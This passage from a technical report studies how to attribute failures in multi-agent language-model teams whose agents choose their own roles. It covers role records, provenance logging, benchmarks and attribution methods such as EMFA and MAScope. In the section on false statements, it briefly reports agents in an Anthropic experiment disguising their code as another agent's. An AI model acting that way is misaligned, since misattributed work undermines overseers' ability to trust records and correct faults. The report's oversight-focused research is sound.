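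Violations are also harder to find if agents can rewrite their roles at any time. An agent that stops checking can change its description to "writer" and then comply with it fully. To find the violation, the analyst has to compare the agent's behaviour with its earlier description and decide whether the agent was free to change it. When a designer specifies the roles, both the description that applies and the agent's freedom to change it are settled in advance.

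### Why the decisive step becomes harder to find

Even with good records and known roles, people disagree about which step was decisive. Chen and colleagues gave three experienced annotators full traces, including the agents' prompts and inputs. Before the annotators discussed their answers, their agreement was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step (Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like kappa). Changing roles remove some of the shortcuts people use to find the responsible agent and step.

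In a fixed team, an analyst who finds a wrong figure in the final report can use the agents' names as a shortcut and go straight to the steps of the one called "checker". In the market report, C's steps include checking, announcing and writing, so the label "checker" is right for only part of the run. Reading all nine steps is easy, but real traces can be thousands of lines long. The mutual information between agents and functions, calculated over successive stretches of the run, measures how well an agent's name still predicts its function.

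If agents also change their names, the software may misidentify them. TraceElephant, for example, extracts names from the trace by pattern matching and gives each new name a new identifier. This works for the systems in the collection. But if C renamed itself "competitor analyst" at step 6, TraceElephant would record two agents, one that stopped checking and disappeared, and a new one with no connection to the checking. Identifiers that don't depend on names avoid this problem.

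Simultaneous actions cause a different problem. Chen and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, assume that exactly one agent acts at each step. Suppose that D publishes the report just as C announces its move to writing. If C's announcement comes first in the log, D published when there was no longer a checker, and could have known this. If D's action comes first, C was still the checker when the unchecked report went out. Which agent is responsible then depends on the order in which the software happened to write two lines. With fixed roles the order would matter less, since C would have been the checker throughout.

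When agents invent roles for each task, there is also no history of which roles tend to fail. Such a history is useful because attributing failures over many runs can work reasonably well even when attributing them in single runs does not. Zhang and colleagues compared human and automated verdicts on 58 failure logs from Magentic-One. The three automated methods were often wrong about individual runs, but like the human experts, they all attributed more failures to the web-browsing agent than to any other. An engineer could work on that agent without knowing which failures it had caused.

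This depends on having the same agents in every run. The other 126 logs in Zhang and colleagues' dataset come from 126 different CaptainAgent teams, so each team has a history of one failure. Grouping by role name would produce histories nearly as short for the ten tasks that Dochkina gave to 16 agents, because each role name occurred fewer than 1.4 times on average.

An analyst can recover part of the history by grouping agents by what they did. Chen and colleagues found that about half of the failures in their collection came from agents that dealt with the outside world or carried out concrete operations, such as browsing the web or editing code. This held for CaptainAgent too, even though it builds a new team for each task. Grouping by function works for errors an agent makes while performing a function, but not for a check that no agent made, because that check isn't in any agent's record.

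There is also some evidence that a stable design helps an analyst decide where to look first. In Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, decisive steps were concentrated early in the run, and Chen and colleagues link them to the initial planning and assignment of work. In CaptainAgent's teams, they were spread over the whole run. Chen and colleagues suggest that building a team for each task lets errors enter at many points, from the selection of agents to the coordination between them. This is plausible, but the three systems differ in many other ways, and a controller assembles CaptainAgent's teams, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of agents choosing their own roles.

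### Handovers in which nobody did anything wrong

At step 6, C saw that the report lacked a section and offered to write it. A and B had no reason to think C had stopped checking, since C hadn't said so. D received a finished report from a team that had announced a checker. Each agent acted reasonably given what it knew, but together they left the figures unchecked.

This is diffuse causation on a small scale. B's wrong conversion has a clear author, but the lapse that let it through may not. If C had claimed at step 6 that all the figures were correct, the lapse would have an author too, because the claim would have been false. As things stand, the duty disappeared between several agents. (How to analyse such failures in detail is a larger subject, because they don't all involve handovers.)

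Every role change is an opportunity for a duty to lapse, so the risk grows with the number of changes. If each handover independently drops a duty with probability p, the probability that at least one of k handovers does so is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 5% and ten handovers, the chance that at least one goes wrong is about 40%. The 5% is only an illustration. Real handovers are also unlikely to be independent, since a team that handles one badly will probably handle others badly too. A team that keeps its roles for the whole run has no handovers of this kind, though its agents can still neglect their duties.

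Reid and colleagues suggest assigning accountability in advance, so that it doesn't depend entirely on finding one decisive actor after a failure. It could be assigned to pre-allocated roles, to system owners or to whoever has the authority to approve an action. A self-organising team lacks pre-allocated roles. Owners and approvers can still be held accountable, but an engineer can't work out which part of a system to repair just by knowing who is accountable for it.

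### Objections

Fixed roles can mislead an analyst too. In the retrieval pipeline that Cao and colleagues trained, the Reader kept its name but largely stopped relying on the passage it was supposed to read. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents may deviate from their assigned roles as their context fills up. An analyst who trusts a fixed name may therefore look in the wrong place. Knowing that roles change would at least lead the analyst to read what the agents did.

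This objection is a good one for wrong actions. Whether or not role names are fixed, the analyst has to look at the functions agents actually performed, and a misleading name may be worse than none. The objection is much weaker for omissions, because a fixed role identifies the agent that should have acted even when that agent neglects it. Cao and colleagues could tell that the Reader had drifted because its role defined what it should do with the passage. If C had been the designated checker throughout, its move to writing would have been a clear case of role drift, and C would have been responsible for the missing check.

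A more radical objection, that attribution does not need roles at all, is correct for errors that can be recognised from their content, such as bad arithmetic, invented facts or broken code. Dividing euros by $1.10 is wrong whoever does it, and an analyst who finds step 4 can repair the failure without knowing anyone's role.

This approach doesn't work for explaining why nobody caught the error. Zhang and colleagues' test replaces a wrong action with a correct one, but a missing check leaves no action to replace. The analyst has to insert a check instead, and inserting one at any of steps 5 to 9 would have corrected the report. That makes five candidate steps and three candidate agents. If every missing check counts as a mistake, the earliest is A's at step 5, but nothing suggests that A should have been checking when it wrote up the market size. To narrow the list, the analyst has to know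 which agent had a duty to check at each step.

Indirect evidence suggests that information about roles helps with ordinary failures too. Chen and colleagues gave an automated investigator the full traces, with and without metadata, which includes the agents' prompts and tools, the task and the design of the system. Without the metadata, accuracy fell from 66% to 57% in identifying the responsible agent and from 30% to 23% in identifying the step. Since the metadata contains much more than roles, removing only the roles could reduce accuracy much less. In the same study, accuracy was almost identical on CaptainAgent's teams and on Magentic-One, which suggests that building a new team for each task doesn't by itself make attribution harder. In both systems, though, the analyst can look up the assigned roles.

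Some self-organising teams, however, may leave a clearer trace than teams with a coordinator. Dochkina's Sequential protocol has a fixed order and visible outputs, so an analyst knows who acted when and what each agent could see. If the fifth agent repeats a wrong figure from the second, the analyst can see where the figure came from and where it could have been corrected. In the Coordinator protocol, workers act in parallel, so none of them can catch another's error while working, and a flaw in the plan may not become apparent until much later.

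Results from Magentic-One, which has a central orchestrator, suggest that a coordinator's plan doesn't always make failures easy to diagnose. Automated attribution found the right step for only 8% of failures whose decisive step came early in the run, compared with 52% of those whose decisive step came late. Chen and colleagues attribute this to mistakes in planning and assignment that often show up only when later work fails. However, these results don't compare Magentic-One with Sequential, and Dochkina measured the quality of the teams' work, not how easily someone could explain their failures. The argument that Sequential's trace has an advantage is therefore based only on how the protocol works.

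That argument is fairly convincing for wrong actions, but for omissions the coordinator has an advantage that a visible order doesn't provide. If a check is missing, the worker is responsible if the plan assigned it to them, and the coordinator is responsible if the plan left it out. Under Sequential, every agent after the error could have chosen to check, but each was free to do something else or sit the task out. The last agent saw all the earlier work and was the only one that could know nobody else would check, but blaming it makes sense only if the team has a rule that the last agent must fill any remaining gap. That rule would give the last agent a duty that somebody fixed before the run.

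## What to record so that roles can be reconstructed

C, D or nobody may be responsible for the missing check in the market report, depending on who had the duty to check after C moved to writing. The team's software could have recorded that information during the run, but it may be impossible to recover after the failure.

Chen and colleagues provide the most useful evidence on what to save. They withheld parts of the trace from an automated investigator and measured how much worse it did. For this they used TraceElephant, a collection of annotated failures they built because the existing benchmark contained only the agents' outputs.

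### What a full trace contains

Chen and colleagues ran CaptainAgent and Magentic-One on questions that require web research and multi-step reasoning, and SWE-Agent on software repairs. Of the 380 traces they kept, 220 were failures: 85 from CaptainAgent, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-Agent.

A small program placed between each system and its language model recorded the runs without changing the agents. It copied every request to the model and every response. It could often capture tool calls too, because agents usually call a tool by writing the request in their output.

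Each trace begins with metadata about the whole run: the task, the name of the system, the agents with their prompts and tools, and the system's design documents and code. For every step, it then contains:

- the step number, and the identifier and name of the agent that acted
- the input, meaning everything the model received before acting, including instructions and earlier messages
- the output
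- a log of any tool call, with its arguments, its result and whether it succeeded

These fields suit a team with fixed roles. The metadata covers the run as a whole, so it has no field for a role that an agent takes on at step 6. The new role may still appear in the agent's later inputs, if the software adds it to the prompt or the agent can see its own announcement of it.

The three annotators discussed every trace any of them had found uncertain until they all agreed. They had divided the traces evenly in the first round, so it is unclear how many traces their initial agreement figures (0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step) cover.

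### Why missing inputs hurt the search for the step

Chen and colleagues tested two kinds of automated investigator, both using GPT-4o. One could browse the trace and open individual steps, while the other received everything in a single prompt. The table shows how often each found the right agent and the right step.

| What the investigator received | Agent (browsing) | Step (browsing) | Agent (single prompt) | Step (single prompt) |
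|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| No metadata | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| No inputs | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Neither | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.16 |

Chen and colleagues report that losing both kinds of information lowers the score for finding the step by 76% and the score for finding the agent by 22%. Those percentages are the gains from restoring the information, measured from the lower scores. The drops are about 43% and 18%. In percentage points they are almost the same (13 and 12), so finding the step is more sensitive to the loss only in relative terms, because its score starts lower.

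Removing the metadata lowered the browsing investigator's score by 9 points for finding the agent and 7 for finding the step, while removing the inputs lowered it by 10 and 11. Inputs and metadata are therefore about equally useful for finding the agent, but inputs are more useful for finding the step.

The market report shows why. At step 4, B divides €40m by 1.10 and gets $36.4m. If B's input gave the rate as $1.10 per euro, B made the mistake. But if an earlier message had garbled the rate into €1.10 per dollar, B was right to divide, and the decisive step is the one that garbled the rate. B's output could be identical in both cases. As Chen and colleagues put it, outputs alone show the order of events but not what each agent had seen when it acted. An investigator can more easily identify the right agent than the right step, since most agents act several times and a wrong step may still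 belong to the right agent.

Removing both kinds of information at once did less damage than the combined damage from removing each alone, presumably because the inputs repeat much of what is in the prompts. A team that can't save everything should probably save the inputs first.

Chen and colleagues also estimate that in at least 21% of the 184 failures in the Who&When dataset, developers could not reliably attribute the failure from the outputs alone. For one of these failures, they had to rerun the original system to restore the missing inputs.

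With 220 failures, each percentage point is about two traces, so small differences in the table don't mean much. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a stronger one might infer more from an incomplete trace. The agents in these three systems don't negotiate their roles. In a team whose agents do, the inputs may well matter even more, because they may be the only place where an agent's current role appears.

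### A role record

TraceElephant's fields would let an analyst find out what C knew at step 6, but not whether C still had to check the figures. For that, a self-organising team needs a role record, with one entry for each period in which an agent holds a role. The design below is a proposal based on the evidence so far, and it would need testing.

The last column fills in the entry for C's checking role, using only what the trace of the market report contains.

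| Field | What belongs in it | C's checking role |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | A code assigned by the software that stays the same all run | C |
| Model version | The exact model that produced the agent's outputs | Missing |
| Role | The name of the role | Checker |
| Duties | What the others may rely on the holder to do, and for which work | "Check the figures", without saying which |
| Proposed by | The agent that suggested the role, and the step | C, at step 2 |
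| Accepted by | The agents that agreed to it, and the step | Nobody |
| First step | When the duties began | 2 |
| Last step | When they ended, and what became of each duty | Missing |

The software should assign each agent's identifier because agents may choose the same names. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents created a code branch called "mvp-game-loop". Assigning identifiers is easy when one organisation runs the whole team but harder when several contribute agents. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the infrastructure that is still missing.

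The model version belongs in the record because the right repair may be to change the model, and a hosted model can change while keeping the same name. Role proposal and acceptance need separate fields because an agent may announce a role and then not take it, as Dochkina's Broadcast protocol allows. In her Sequential protocol, no agent formally accepts another's choice, so the acceptance field would stay blank, which would show an analyst that no agent had confirmed the arrangement.

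The last-step field is where the verdicts on the market report diverge. To fill it, the software could ask any agent that announces new work what will happen to each duty it still holds. The agent could keep the duty, mark it as finished, drop it, or transfer it to an agent that accepts it. Suppose C had replied at step 6 that it was dropping the checking. The record would then have shown the following before D published anything:

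| Duty | Steps 2–5 | Steps 6–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Check the figures | C | Nobody |

If C had replied that it was keeping the duty, the table would list C in both columns, and C would be responsible for the missing check. Either way, the analyst does not have to guess what the team understood.

Besides role entries, the record needs to include the steps and file versions that each action depended on. For example, if the agents keep their figures in a shared file called "notes" and the software numbers each version, the record should include the version number that each action relied on.

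| Step | Agent | Function | Used | Produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Searching | Two web sources | Notes, version 1 |
| 3 | C | Checking | Notes, version 1; the same sources | Confirmation of version 1 |
| 4 | B | Calculating | Notes, version 1 | Notes, version 2, with the $36.4m |
| 5 | A | Writing | Notes, version 2 | Section on market size |
| 7 | C | Writing | Web sources on competitors | Section on competitors |
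| 8 | A | Assembling | Both sections | Report, version 1 |
| 9 | D | Publishing | Report, version 1 | Published report |

Steps 2 and 6 are announcements and belong with the role entries. The analyst traces the published report back to version 2 of the notes, but C checked only version 1. The analyst can see this gap regardless of what C said about its duties. Without version numbers, the log would show only that C had checked the notes and A had used them, and nothing would look wrong.

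The dependencies in the record show that no agent checked the converted figure, and the role entries show which agent, if any, was supposed to check it.

### Work passed through files and shared boards

When agent B opens notes that agent A saved earlier, work passes from A to B without a message, so an analyst who looks only for messages will miss the handoff. To capture it, the software has to log every read and write, along with the version of the file. A version number is enough if one program controls all the changes. Otherwise, the software can calculate a hash, a short code that changes whenever the contents do. Ordinary version control isn't enough because it records who changed a file but not who read it.

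Tool logs can also be incomplete. If an agent runs a script that rewrites 20 files, the log may contain only the command that started the script. *Agent libOS*, a 2026 paper on software for running agents, describes AgentSight, a system that addresses this by matching an agent's exchanges with its model to the effects detected by the operating system.

Logging what agents read also helps when they act simultaneously. In the previous section, responsibility could depend on whether C's announcement or D's publication came first in the log. If D's input didn't contain the announcement, D acted without the information that C had moved on, regardless of the order in the log. Similarly, a message on a shared board counts as a warning only to the agents that opened it.

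How hard a file is to trace depends on how much the agents share it. Anthropic measured sharing in groups of agents building a computer game through a shared forum and code repository. For each file an agent worked on, the researchers calculated the proportion that other agents had written. They then averaged these proportions, giving more weight to files in which the agent had written a larger share. For example, an agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another would score 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

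The typical agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Mythos Preview kept mostly to its own files, while agents on Claude Sonnet 5 shared files much more. Knowing which file contains an error nearly identifies its author when agents keep to their own files, but when they share files, the analyst needs the history of the particular lines.

A dependency in the log means only that an agent had some information available, which it may have ignored. *Agent libOS* similarly says that the links in its own records describe how the records connect, and do not establish that one event caused another. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of records of agent runs, adds that a tool's output may influence a decision without giving good grounds for it.

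### What existing standards cover

A team that wants to keep a role record can base its format partly on existing work. PROV is a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for describing provenance, the history of how something came to be. It has been stable for years, and *PROV DM* sets out its data model. OpenTelemetry, a newer project, has a shared vocabulary for the logs that software produces while running.

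PROV describes entities (such as files), activities, and the agents responsible for those activities. An activity can use one entity and generate another. Step 4 of the market report is an activity that used version 1 of the notes and generated version 2, with B as the agent. These terms cover the dependency part of the record well.

According to W3C's *Prov Mappings*, the link between an agent and an activity can include a role and a plan. The standard also covers delegation, in which an agent receives authority and responsibility from another agent or assigns them to itself, so it suits a team whose agents choose their own work.

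However, PROV defines "role" more narrowly than this report does. OpenProvenance's *Interface Role*, part of the documentation for a software library, quotes the definition as "the function of an entity or agent with respect to an activity". If C never performs the second check, there is no checking activity to attach the role to. The team could treat "holding the checking duty" as an activity with a start and an end, but it would have to define that activity itself.

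*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adapts PROV to language-model agents by adding categories for prompts, model calls, responses and tools, so that an analyst can trace a bad decision back to the data behind it. The paper demonstrates this on a planned system for controlling a metal 3D printer, in which an agent's decision about one layer affects its decision about the next, so an early error could spread through the whole part. The evaluation was preliminary, and the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation didn't exist yet. The format can hold further details about an agent, but the first implementation saves only its identifier and name.

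OpenTelemetry's vocabulary is better suited to everyday logging. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists an agent's identifier, name, version and description, as well as its messages and tool calls. It also covers the model-version field by recording the requested model (such as "gpt-4") separately from the model that responded (such as "gpt-4-0613"). The message format uses the word "role", but there it means whether a message came from a user, the model or a tool.

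| Part of the role record | W3C PROV | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Yes | Yes |
| Model version | Through extensions such as PROV-AGENT | Yes |
| Role | As a function within an activity | Only as a free-form description |
| Duties | Partly, through plans | Only if they appear in saved instructions |
| Proposal and acceptance | Delegation, but no field for acceptance | No |
| First and last step of a role | Only if the team treats the role as an activity | No |
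| Inputs and file versions | Yes | Inputs are optional; no field for file versions |

The April 2026 text of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* makes input messages and system instructions "opt-in". This is a serious weakness for failure analysis, because an engineer who keeps the default settings does not record the information that mattered most in finding the decisive step. The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that they moved to their own repository in June 2026, still had the status "Development", and had no official release as of 21 August.

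PlexusOne's *OpenTelemetry Semantic Conventions for Agentic AI*, a small open-source project, comes closer to the role record. It adds fields for tasks and for handoffs, which it describes as communication and delegation between agents. Those fields would capture a duty that C passed to D, but they would probably miss what happened at step 6, because C didn't communicate with anyone about the checking. A handoff log needs to be paired with a list of open duties, because a duty that lapses without being handed off leaves no entry in the log.

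Wang, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing agents and found no benchmark in their catalogue that evaluates the whole chain of provenance. They acknowledge that their search wasn't exhaustive and that nobody outside the team checked their coding. Still, the finding suggests that researchers largely haven't tested whether richer records improve attribution in practice, apart from comparisons like the one in TraceElephant.

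### Recovering functions when nobody recorded the roles

Many analysts will have to work with a trace that has no role record. They can often reconstruct what each agent did, using the following procedure:

1. Write down a short list of functions, such as searching, calculating, checking, writing and coordinating, with a definition and an example of each.
2. Hide agent names, role names and phrases such as "as the reviewer, I…", but keep the data and tool results that each step used.
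3. Have two people label every step independently, with "unclear" as an option. A language model can help with long traces if people check a sample of its labels.
4. Measure the agreement between the labellers, and revise any definitions that caused confusion.
5. Restore the identifiers and set out each agent's functions in order.

Hiding the role names from labellers matters because the analyst will later compare the labelled functions with the claimed roles. A labeller who sees "Verifier" beside a step is likely to label it as checking, whatever the agent actually did, so the comparison could miss a mismatch.

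In an example trace from Chen and colleagues' paper, about planning a trip to Walt Disney World, an agent called VerifierAgent is asked at step 5 to verify the plan. It replies that the plan is feasible and that one type of ticket is optional. The step has no tool log, and the reply doesn't compare the plan with anything. Chen and colleagues describe this step as checking consistency and feasibility, but a labeller who saw only the reply might reasonably call it an unsupported approval.

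If the software identified agents by name and an agent renamed itself, the analyst also has to link the two names. Inputs can help, because if the context of a seemingly new agent begins with the private history of one that has just disappeared, the two are presumably the same agent.

For the market report, the procedure would show C checking at step 3 and writing at step 7, and no one checking after step 3. This tells the analyst that the checks stopped, but not whether C was still supposed to check. The analyst can search the trace for promises, requests and acceptances, and should mark any duty inferred from them as an inference. If the agents never settled whether C should keep checking, the analyst cannot recover an answer.

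### False statements, storage and privacy

Agents' statements about roles and authorship can be false. Anthropic reports that agents in one of its experiments sometimes disguised their code as another agent's. The software should therefore identify an author by the credentials the agent used, not by a signature in the file. This requires a separate account for each agent, because agents that share an account look identical in the log.

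The log should also be stored where the agents can't edit it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found little reporting of traces that reveal tampering, so analysts can't assume that this protection exists. If C claims to have checked version 2 of the notes, even an unaltered log can show only whether C opened that version, not whether C compared the figures properly.

Saving every input can take a lot of space, because each input may repeat the whole conversation so far. If every step adds m tokens of text and the model receives all the earlier text each time, the inputs over n steps come to

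m × n(n − 1) / 2

With 500 tokens per step, 30 steps produce 15,000 tokens of output but 217,500 tokens of input, and 300 steps produce 150,000 and about 22.4 million. Most of the input repeats earlier messages, so the software can save each message once and, for each step, a list of the messages the agent received. It must also save any summaries or cuts it made, or the analyst will reconstruct an input the agent never received.

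Deleting the full logs of successful runs after a short time also saves space. A sample is worth keeping, because successful runs contain mistakes and role changes too, and an analyst needs them for comparison.

Privacy is harder to deal with. OpenTelemetry warns that input messages are likely to contain personal data, which is presumably why saving them is optional. Chen and colleagues largely avoided the problem by using public tasks and a browser without personal history. They also filtered the traces for personal identifiers and local file paths, then inspected each one by hand. A company whose agents handle customers' accounts can't avoid personal data by choosing public tasks, and inspecting every trace by hand would expose that data to another person.

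Redaction can preserve some of the evidence. If the software replaces a customer's name with the same code wherever it appears, the analyst can still follow the customer's record from one agent to the next. Replacing a figure with a hash is less useful, because the analyst can see that two agents used the same figure but can't tell whether the figure was wrong.

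## Finding the responsible agent and step from the record

An analyst who has a trace, and ideally a role record too, still has to read through it and decide which agent and step probably caused the failure. Researchers have tried using language models for this. The models' scores show roughly how far to trust an answer that nobody has tested by re-running the team. Most of the scores come from Who&When, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues published along with their definition of the decisive error.

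### The Who&When benchmark

The 184 annotated failures in Who&When come from 127 systems. 126 of these are CaptainAgent teams with one failure each, and the other is Magentic-One, with 58. The systems were answering real-world questions from two test sets, GAIA and AssistantBench. These questions typically require an agent to gather information from several places and combine it.

The 84 hours of annotation come to about 27 minutes per failure. When an agent had searched the web, the annotators had to open the same pages to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. They discussed the labels they were unsure about (15% to 30%) until all three agreed, then checked one another's work. A method that disagrees with a label isn't necessarily wrong, because the annotators were initially unsure about many of the labels and the logs leave out the agents' inputs.

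### Three ways to read a log

Zhang and colleagues tested three procedures, mostly with GPT-4o:

- All at once: the model receives the question and the whole log, and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model receives the log one step at a time and decides whether the latest step contains a mistake. The search stops at the first "yes".
- Halving: the model receives the whole log and decides which half contains the mistake. It then receives only that half, and so on until one step remains.

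For a log of 64 steps, these methods take 1, up to 64, and 6 model calls respectively (6 because 2⁶ = 64). The table gives their average cost and accuracy on Magentic-One's logs. The hybrid method reads the whole log at once to choose an agent, then checks only that agent's actions step by step.

| Procedure | Calls for 64 steps | Tokens per log | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 1 | 17,106 | 57.0% | 4.4% |
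| Step by step | Up to 64 | 87,720 | 36.0% | 7.9% |
| Halving | 6 | 34,659 | 44.0% | 6.9% |
| Hybrid | 1, plus up to one per step of the suspect | 149,177 | 57.0% | 12.3% |

Another table in the same paper gives 54.3% instead of 57.0% for reading the whole log at once. Halving requires the model to read about twice as much text as a single reading, because it reads the whole log, then half of it, then a quarter, and so on, which adds up to nearly two logs.

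In the study's best-known results, reading the whole record at once identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time, and going through it step by step identified the responsible step 14.2% of the time. No single procedure achieved both figures. Each is an average over both kinds of team, and over tests with and without the correct answer to the question.

Even these figures slightly overstate how well the procedures work. CaptainAgent's logs have at most ten steps, so random guessing finds the right step 19.1% of the time. When the model didn't have the correct answer, all three procedures scored lower than that on those logs, between 13.5% and 16.6%. On the longest Magentic-One logs, which run to 130 steps, step accuracy fell almost to zero.

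Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much of the run the model sees. It has to compare the agents' behaviour over the whole run to choose between them, but a long text makes it hard to locate one particular step. Even so, the all-at-once procedure tends to get close to the right step. On Magentic-One's logs, its answer was within five steps of the labelled one 43.1% of the time, compared with 33.6% for the step-by-step procedure. A close answer is very useful because an analyst will read around the suspected step anyway.

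Role changes probably hinder the two procedures that read only part of the log. In the market report, C announces at step 2 that it will check the figures, then switches to writing at step 6. A model that reads step by step stops at B's wrong conversion at step 4, before C switches. It correctly identifies B as the source of the error but can't explain why the error stayed in the report. Halving may split the log between steps 5 and 6, so the model would then see C either take on the checking or leave it, but not both.

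### Following an error through the run

Scores have improved a lot since 2025, and much of the improvement came from better procedures. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) again used GPT-4o without giving it the correct answers. The table compares their method, EMFA, with the best score from any of the three original procedures under the same conditions.

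| Logs | What the method had to find | Best 2025 procedure | EMFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaptainAgent teams | Agent | 51.1% | 66.7% |
| CaptainAgent teams | Step | 16.6% | 50.0% |
| Magentic-One | Agent | 53.4% | 74.1% |
| Magentic-One | Step | 8.8% | 32.8% |

EMFA is a five-stage method meant to distinguish the step that introduced an error from the later steps that only passed it on.

1. It writes down what a successful answer would need, using only the question. It then looks through the last five steps, from the end backwards, for the one that gives the final answer. If there is no answer, it takes the last step of the run. This is where the failure became visible, which may be long after its cause.
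2. It turns the log into a graph. An arrow runs from step i to step j if step j used information that step i produced. The graph also groups consecutive steps into subtasks and links each subtask to the later ones that reused its results.
3. It follows the arrows backwards from the final step and keeps only the steps that fed into it, directly or indirectly. A model then goes through these in chronological order and notes where an error entered, where it was passed on or altered, and where someone corrected it. Separately, the model looks for loops, in which agents keep pursuing the same objective without getting anywhere.
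4. It picks at most two suspects from the error paths and at most two from the loops. On the error paths, it prefers the earliest error that nobody corrected and that affected later work. In a loop, it looks for the step that started the repetition or kept it going.
5. For each suspect, a model judges whether a minimal repair of that step would have prevented the failure.

In the last stage, the model does a counterfactual check by reasoning about what would have happened, without rerunning anything. Liao and colleagues defend this on the grounds that the human labels also rest on judgement. That defence is fair for scoring the benchmark, but a model can accept its own account of what would have happened even when that account is wrong.

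Applied to the market report, the graph would look roughly like this:

| Step | Place in the graph |
|---|---|
| 1, A finds the figures | Correct, and used at steps 3 and 4 |
| 3, C confirms the figures | No later step uses the confirmation, so it drops out |
| 4, B converts to dollars | The error enters here |
| 5, A writes the section | Passes the error on |
| 7, C writes about competitors | Feeds into the report but has nothing to do with the error |
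| 8, A assembles the report | Passes the error on |
| 9, D publishes | The failure becomes visible |

EMFA should therefore identify B and step 4 without role names, which is encouraging for teams that invent their roles. But it would probably miss the lapsed check. No later step uses information from C's announcements at steps 2 and 6, so the backward search would discard them. The method includes simple checks for required actions that agents left out, but something has to establish that an action was required. An analyst with a role record could do this by linking each duty to the steps that relied on it.

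Both kinds of search contribute. Without the search for error paths, accuracy in identifying the responsible step fell to 1.7% for Magentic-One, or one log out of 58. Without the search for loops, it fell from 50.0% to 33.3% for CaptainAgent's teams but hardly changed for Magentic-One. Looking for repetition seems especially useful in a self-organising team, where two agents may keep passing the same work back and forth because neither has accepted it.

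EMFA also has fixed rules for awkward cases, such as whether to blame the author of a bad plan or the agent that carried it out. These rules may suit Who&When's labels better than they suit another team's failures. For example, when every agent in a team picks its own work, there may be no author of the plan.

The margin over rival methods is small. Liao and colleagues report a gain of 3.45 percentage points over the previous best on Magentic-One's logs, or two more of the 58 failures traced correctly. Replacing GPT-4o with any of three newer open-weight models lowered accuracy in identifying the step, to about 40% for CaptainAgent's teams, possibly because the prompts suited GPT-4o. Anyone who adopts the method with a different model should test it on some failures they already understand.

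### Using the communication structure

Another approach starts from who talks to whom. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, distinguish four communication structures:

- layered: work passes forward through a series of stages
- centralised: agents communicate through a hub
- decentralised: agents deal with each other as peers
- shared message pool: agents post to a common space and read from it

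The MAScope system identifies which of the 14 MAST failure modes occurred in a run, which helps an analyst decide what to look for. It doesn't locate the responsible agent or step.

MAScope first infers the team's structure from the trace. It replaces the agents' names with placeholders, condenses the trace to about 4,000 tokens of relevant passages, and has a model list up to 24 relations between agents. In these relations, one agent may control another, use its output, give it feedback, read from a shared pool, or act independently. The model must cite a supporting passage for each relation, and a set of rules rejects relations that the passage doesn't support. The remaining relations determine the structure. Because the names are hidden, the result depends on what the agents did and not on what they called themselves, which suits a team with changing roles.

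A second model then reads the trace together with the structure, a short description of how such teams typically fail, and a list of how often each failure mode occurs in them. For a structure τ and a failure mode c, that frequency is

π_τ(c) = N_τ,c / N_τ

where N_τ is the number of earlier traces with that structure and N_τ,c is the number of those that had the failure. If 30 of 100 layered teams had failed to verify their work, the model would see 0.30 for that mode, with an instruction to check it against the evidence.

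Liu and colleagues measured the effect with macro-F1, using 851 traces from the MAST dataset. The F1 score for a failure mode combines the share of the failures the model reports that are correct with the share of actual failures it finds. Macro-F1, which has a maximum of 1, averages these scores over all 14 modes, so a rare failure mode counts as much as a common one.

| Model | Trace only | With the true structure |
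|---|---|---|
| gpt-mini | 0.173 | 0.350 |
| gpt-5.4 | 0.372 | 0.399 |

The information doubled the cheap model's score but barely helped the stronger one, which could presumably work out much of the structure by itself. gpt-mini scored 0.346 with the structure that MAScope recovered, almost the same as with the true structure.

The association between structure and failure in the 851 traces is highly significant (p of about 10⁻⁷⁰), but it may reflect differences between three systems rather than an effect of structure. Every layered trace comes from ChatDev, every centralised one from Magentic, and every shared-pool one from MetaGPT, so the test can't separate the two explanations. MAScope recovered the structure correctly for 93.8% of these traces, but for only 76.5% of 408 traces that Liu and colleagues generated with a single codebase, where differences between systems could not reveal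 the structure.

The most relevant finding for self-organising teams is that decentralised teams tend towards role violations, in which peers wait for each other or get confused about who does what. This is plausible, since no hub settles disputes, but none of the 851 natural traces is decentralised. All 609 decentralised traces come from two collections that Liu and colleagues constructed, 102 from the single-codebase set and 507 from a set in which they planted faults. In the larger set, the failure labels follow from the planted fault, so the frequency of role violations depends at least partly on which faults the researchers chose. It is therefore weak evidence of how often role violations occur when no one plants a fault.

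MAScope also relies on a system's structure staying the same, because it recovers the structure once and reuses it for every later run. Liu and colleagues project that, over 1,000 traces with gpt-5.4, this would cost about 6% as much as repeated diagnosis. A team that reorganises itself would need a new analysis for each run, and perhaps for each part of a run, which would remove much of the saving.

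Structure and roles can also change separately. The agents in the market report share a set of notes throughout, so the structure stays the same while C switches from checking to writing. MAScope might still help here, because it lists unclaimed verification duties among the typical failures of shared-pool teams. That would point an analyst to the missing check, but not to the agent that should have made it.

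### Other methods and their scores

Several other methods approach the same problem from different directions.

AgenTracer is a model with 8 billion parameters trained specifically for attribution. Its training examples came from runs in which researchers had planted a fault or replayed a failure with a correction. A2P uses a prompt to guide an existing model through counterfactual reasoning, without further training.

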